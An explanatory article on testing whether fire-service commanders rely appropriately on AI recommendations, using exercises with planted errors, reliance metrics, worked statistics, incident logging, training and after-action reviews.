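A department that lets its officers override an AI still needs to know whether they override it at the right times. Real incidents rarely show this. If a commander moves a crew on the AI's recommendation and nobody gets hurt, the advice may have been good, or the crew may have been lucky despite bad advice. In an exercise, the organisers can know the right answer because they wrote the scenario.

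### An exercise with planted errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has three steps that adapt well to a fire exercise: establish the answer independently, keep a verified reference, and introduce one known error. Two or three experienced officers could work through the scenario separately, without the AI, and write down what they would do at each decision. The organisers drop any decision on which these officers disagree, because nobody could say which advice was wrong. They then script the AI's outputs, most of them right and unsurprising, and add a few of three other kinds. At a simulated warehouse fire, these might be:

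| Kind of output | What the screen shows | What someone can find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | "Send Engine 3 in by the rear door", based on an old floor plan | A firefighter at the back can see that the door now leads to a locked storeroom. |
| **Right but surprising** | "Withdraw from the office", although there is no smoke in it | A thermal camera shows the floor heating from below. |
| **Missing** | No low-air alarm, because a sensor has lost its connection | The last reading is nine minutes old, and the crew can read its own gauges. |

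The rehearsal includes surprising but correct advice because a team could otherwise catch every error by rejecting anything that looks odd. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) likewise argues that any work test of whether people catch an AI's errors must also measure whether they leave its correct output alone. The missing alarm tests for omission errors.

At least one participant must be able to find the evidence against the wrong advice in time, or the team can catch the error only by luck. Organisers should sometimes give that evidence to the most junior person present, to see whether it reaches the commander.

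Three people need to know which outputs are wrong: the exercise director, the person who feeds the outputs to the screen, and a safety officer who takes no part in the scenario. The officer supervising the AI shouldn't know, because their tone could give the error away. Everyone else should know that some exercises that year will contain wrong advice, but not which ones. The department should promise never to plant errors at a real incident. It should run the exercise on a separate copy of the software so that no false floor plan stays in the live system. If the exercise uses real flames or ladders, the planted advice may concern only simulated hazards, and anyone can halt the exercise by saying "real emergency".

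Participants will hide their mistakes if a score can hurt their careers. Before the first exercise, the chief should state in writing that results won't count towards discipline or promotion, and the published results should leave out names. Public-records law may limit what the chief can promise, so the department's lawyer should see the wording first.

The debriefing has to happen the same day, since a firefighter who goes home believing a planted falsehood about a chemical is worse off than before. The director first asks which outputs people suspected, then reveals all the planted ones. For each error, the group works out whether nobody checked, somebody noticed but stayed silent, or somebody spoke and the commander dismissed it. More practice at checking would help only in the cases where nobody checked.

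*Known Good, Known Bad* also recommends comparing neutral conditions with explicit requests for an audit. Some teams could get an ordinary briefing while others are told that at least one recommendation will be wrong. If only the second group catches the errors, the officers can find them but don't normally look.

### What to measure

It is tempting to ask officers how much they trust the AI, but the answer doesn't show whether they trust it at the right times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that measures of trust don't reveal whether people rely on an AI appropriately. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so there is no established standard for experienced commanders either. A department could start with these measures:

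| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Right advice followed | Right recommendations followed, as a share of all right recommendations |
| Wrong advice followed | Wrong recommendations followed, as a share of all wrong recommendations |
| Missing warnings made good | Hazards the team found without a warning, as a share of those the AI should have flagged |
| Time to decide | Time from the recommendation appearing to the order, reported separately for right and wrong advice |
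| Challenges raised | Wrong recommendations that somebody questioned aloud, as a share of all wrong recommendations |
| Challenges answered | Challenges that led to a changed order or a stated reason, as a share of all challenges |
| Performance without the AI | Correct decisions on similar problems with the AI switched off |

For the last measure, the organisers need two sets of problems of similar difficulty. Half the teams use the AI on the first set and the other half use it on the second, so that an easier set doesn't make the AI look better or worse than it is.

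### A worked example

Suppose a team makes 40 decisions, each with two options, and the AI recommends the right option in 30 of them. The team follows 27 of the 30 right recommendations (90%) and 6 of the 10 wrong ones (60%). When it rejects the other 4 wrong recommendations, it chooses the right option, because there are only two. The team is therefore right in 27 + 4 = 31 decisions (77.5%), compared with 30 (75%) for the AI alone.

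The team caught four of the AI's errors but overrode three good recommendations, so its checking gained one correct decision, a difference that could easily be luck. To judge whether the AI helped, the department needs to compare this result with the same team's score without it. If the team gets 28 out of 40 without the AI, the AI probably helped a little, but if it gets 34, the AI is making the commanders' decisions worse.

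The 60% figure is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten wrong recommendations. Its 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 31% to 83%. The team would catch more than two-thirds of the AI's errors at the low end of that range, but only about one in six at the high end. A chief would need to respond very differently to these two rates, and the exercise can't show which is closer to the truth.

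| Wrong recommendations | Followed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |

Narrowing the range to about ten points either way takes roughly 100 wrong recommendations. If one in four recommendations is wrong, that means 400 decisions, or 40 exercises of ten decisions each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% after training, a department needs nearly 100 wrong recommendations before the training and nearly 100 more afterwards. The actual numbers are higher because one officer's decisions tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number of decisions from different officers.

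Few departments can do this alone, but several could pool results from the same set of tabletop problems, which take minutes each and need no fire engines. Departments should not grade an individual officer on responses to only ten wrong recommendations, but a small exercise can still expose a specific weakness. If all six teams follow the same wrong recommendation about a roof, the department should find out why, however wide the interval is.

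Planting errors this often also biases the results. If an AI is wrong one time in four in an exercise but one time in 20 at real incidents, officers will be warier of it in the exercise, which therefore probably understates how much bad advice they follow at real incidents. Organisers can reduce this bias by running many exercises in which the AI is always right and placing the errors late in the others, after a run of good advice.

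### Why the override rate says little

The team in the example overrode the AI seven times in 40 decisions, a rate of 17.5%. Two other teams could have the same rate and perform very differently:

| Team | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team in the example | 3 | 4 | 31 (77.5%) |
| A team that rejects only good advice | 7 | 0 | 23 (57.5%) |
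| A team that rejects only bad advice | 0 | 7 | 37 (92.5%) |

A chief who sets a target for overrides could get the second team. Seattle's fire department had a similar gap in its evidence. It could report how much nurse-line transfers had risen, but not whether callers were better off.

The share of advice that a team follows is also misleading, because a team may follow advice because it agrees or because it defers. A commander who had already decided to send Engine 3 to the back isn't deferring to an AI that recommends it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first decision matches the AI's advice.

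Suppose the team in the example had stated a provisional decision each time before seeing the screen:

| First decision | AI's advice | Cases | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 22 | Kept its decision in all 22 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Changed to the right option in 5, kept the wrong one in 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | Kept the right option in 4, changed to the wrong one in 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Kept its decision in all 3 |

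The totals are the same as before, but 25 of the 33 recommendations the team followed matched what it had already chosen. The advice changed its decision only eight times, five for the better and three for the worse, which raised its score from 29 to 31. The team had already made the same mistake in three of the six cases where it followed a wrong recommendation.

Researchers disagree about how to count those three. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional approach that classes any acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, and a newer one that counts only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. Of their 22 studies, ten used the traditional approach and ten used the newer one. This team over-relied in six of ten cases by the traditional approach and in three of seven by the newer one. The newer approach is better for measuring deference, but it ignores the danger that when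 an AI agrees with a commander's mistake, people may stop checking before they find it.

### What the incident log should hold

A log from a real incident can support the same analysis only if it records what people thought before the AI's advice reached them.

| Entry | What it helps reviewers find out |
|---|---|
| The exact recommendation, when it appeared, and the software version | What people saw, and whether an update changed its accuracy |
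| The age of the data and any failed sensors | Whether there was a reason for doubt on the screen |
| The commander's provisional decision, and whether the commander had already seen the advice | Whether the commander agreed or deferred |
| The order, its time and the reason for it | What the advice changed, and how long that took |
| Each challenge, the role of the person who made it, and the reply | Who speaks up, and whether anybody answers |
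| The number of recommendations in the previous ten minutes | Whether checking weakens under load |
| Hazards that people found and the AI had not flagged | Omissions by the AI |

Nobody has time to type all this at a fire, but the software can fill in the first two rows and the workload count, and a recording of the command post can supply most of the rest if the commander speaks the provisional decision aloud. Departments need to do this only for decisions that their deference table marks "check first". If the recording contains no provisional decision, reviewers should enter "unknown" instead of assuming the commander agreed.

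Reviewers also have to judge which decision was right, and they tend to be harsh on decisions that turned out badly. Two officers who weren't involved in the incident could each read what the commander knew at the time, with the outcome and the AI's advice removed, and say what they would have done. If they disagree, the case goes into the log without a verdict. This will leave many real decisions unclassified, which is a good reason to treat exercises as the main measurement and incidents as a check on them.

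### Warning signs

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. It suggests examining the quality of overrides, how often people escalate concerns, near-miss reports, and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

An override rate close to zero is one warning sign. It may be fine if the AI is very accurate, so the department has to compare the override rate with the AI's error rate in testing. Suppose the AI was wrong in 10% of tests and a commander has accepted 60 recommendations in a row. If the AI is as accurate at incidents as in tests, the chance that all 60 were right is less than 1 in 500. The commander has almost certainly followed some bad advice, and the reviewers should look for it.

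Another warning sign is that only senior staff raise challenges. This may be innocent, since officers at the command post see more of the AI's output than a firefighter on a ladder does. An exercise can show whether it is by giving the decisive evidence to a junior member. If battalion chiefs question most of the errors they could have noticed and recruits question almost none of theirs, the authority gradient is too steep, even if the commander runs briefings politely.

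Approvals may also get faster as the workload rises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that human approval of each decision turns into rubber-stamping as decisions multiply. If a commander spends 30 seconds on a recommendation in a quiet hour and four seconds in a busy one, four seconds is too short for a radio call to the roof. Quick approval is harmless when the commander had already reached the same decision, so approval times should be compared only for cases where the commander's decision and the recommendation initially differed. The best response is usually to cut the number of recommendations, since telling busy commanders to be more careful doesn't give them more time.

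One audit isn't enough, because reliance on the assistant can change over time. The same source describes research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their old habits. A fire department might come to rely on its assistant more or less, and should repeat the measurements after every major software update.

### Training people on failures

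Exercises with planted errors can train people as well as test them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also failed during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults.

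In the test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed one. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the rates were almost the same (22% and 18%), apparently because the first group had learned the same lesson from one real failure.

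The last fault produced a wrong diagnosis, which neither group had met in training. Overall, 74% of the students followed it, with similar proportions in each group. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the information needed to prove it wrong. An earlier experiment by the same laboratory found the reverse effect. Students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't watch more closely for missed alarms.

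Only 23 students completed the 2008 experiment, and none had used the system before, so the exact percentages may not carry over to fire officers. But the pattern suggests that an exercise with only wrong recommendations won't prepare a crew for a silent air sensor, and that a slide with the warning "the AI can make mistakes" does little. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a medical review, likewise reports a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors who had completed AI-literacy training.

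*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the wider research, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The spacecraft results are compatible with this, since training greatly reduced one kind of error but almost a fifth of the trained group still made it. The effect of training may also depend on how recent the failure is. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that failures affect people's reliance more strongly than good experiences do. A single dramatic error in an exercise could therefore also make officers reject sound advice for a while, which the surprising but correct recommendations guard against.

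### Getting to know an AI teammate

Officers also need to learn what the AI is good at. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues had 60 people, mostly regular video-game players, fly a simulated surveillance mission alongside an AI-controlled aircraft. A third read a six-page description of the AI first, a third flew a practice round with it, and the rest did neither.

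Reading and practice both led people to give the AI the dangerous work sooner, which made sense because its aircraft was sturdier. Readers better understood how the AI worked but were more cautious with it, and several needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. People who had practised were more willing to let it act on its own. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for those who had done neither.

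Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free experimentation. That is sensible for a fire department too, though the evidence is modest. The AI in this study took orders and gave no advice, so the result is about how quickly people learn to use an AI teammate, not whether they can tell when it is wrong. Seven participants also steered the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft. A department might see the same problem in a new planning officer who spends the whole incident adjusting the AI adviser's settings.

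Current practice in the fire service is less organised. According to FireRescue1, staff often see a demonstration of a chatbot, perhaps take a short class on writing prompts, and then experiment on their own. Brown, Falkenstein-Smith and colleagues, in *From prompting to performance*, propose job performance requirements, the format that fire services use to define what a trained person must be able to do. They divide AI competence into four levels that depend on the task, not the rank:

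- Awareness, for everyone, includes recognising false or biased output.
- Operations, for people who use AI in their work, includes checking output for accuracy and against department policy.
- Specialist, for those who build or connect systems, includes testing them against defined standards.
- Strategist, for managers, includes deciding whether the department should use a system at all.

No standards body has adopted this proposal, and its worked examples are about documents and meetings. None of its requirements covers rejecting a recommendation during an incident. A department could write one that does: "Given ten recommendations in a timed exercise, some of them wrong, state a provisional decision, name the evidence checked, and give a reason for each recommendation rejected." The department could start with the tasks that Smith and Falkestein-Smith rank in the top class, those involving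 an immediate danger to life.

### Losing skill through long reliance

Using a reliable AI every day may make people worse at working without it. The best evidence is conflicting and comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen.

Sánchez describes a study of doctors who worked without such software after using it routinely. They found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before the software arrived. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the fall.

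Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI.

| Examinations finding a growth of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

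After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The AI improved the less experienced doctors' performance while it was on, but they showed no measurable gain or loss in skill once it was off. The study can't rule out a moderate loss, because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last period.

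Short experiments on other tasks found that using AI can affect later unaided performance within a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on a reading task solved 76% of the later problems without it, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people did better on logic puzzles with AI than they did afterwards on their own. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

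None of this shows how fast an incident commander's judgement would fade. A commander may be at greater risk than a doctor who examines patients every day, because serious fires are rare and following the AI in one means missing a chance to practise. The risk may also increase as the AI does more of the work. Manzey and colleagues found that people had trouble returning to manual work after using the most automated of the aids they tested.

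A department should measure unaided performance before it introduces the AI, because it can't recover that baseline later. It can then run some exercises each year with the AI switched off and a few in which the AI fails halfway through. Officers who command the first ten minutes of an incident should do these exercises first, because they are the most likely to be alone when the AI fails.

### Adapting the after-action review

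Fire crews already have a suitable occasion for discussing the AI. The after-action review, which the US Army developed, is a short discussion that the people involved hold as soon as possible after an incident. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group's pocket guide gives it four questions, and each needs only a small addition:

| Question | What to add about the AI |
|---|---|
| What was planned? | What was the AI supposed to watch or recommend, and who was supposed to check it? |
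| What actually happened? | What did you think before you saw its advice? What did it get wrong or fail to flag? |
| Why did it happen? | Why did it seem sensible to follow or reject the advice at the time? Did anyone have a doubt they didn't voice? |
| What can we do next time? | Which check, alarm setting or rule should change, and who will change it? |

NWCG's *After Action Reviews*, a guide from the same group, suggests spending about a quarter of the time on the first two questions, a quarter on the third and half on the last. It tells leaders to open by saying that the discussion isn't meant to assign blame, to keep it confidential, and to ask quiet people for their view by name. Asking quiet people is particularly useful when an AI is involved, because the log will already contain the AI's and the commander's versions of events but not the doubts of a firefighter who said nothing.

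NWCG advises leaders to start the discussion by sharing their own thoughts about the day. A commander who begins with "I accepted the rear-door advice too quickly" makes it easier for others to admit mistakes. Explaining first why the advice was sound makes it harder for them to disagree. People should also give their own accounts before anyone displays the log, and the AI shouldn't draft the summary of its own performance.

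Crews are unlikely to sit through all four questions after a 16-hour shift. In NWCG's "chainsaw" version, the crew stands in a circle and each person answers one question in about 30 seconds, while someone notes the answers for later. "What did you see today that the AI didn't?" would fit that format.
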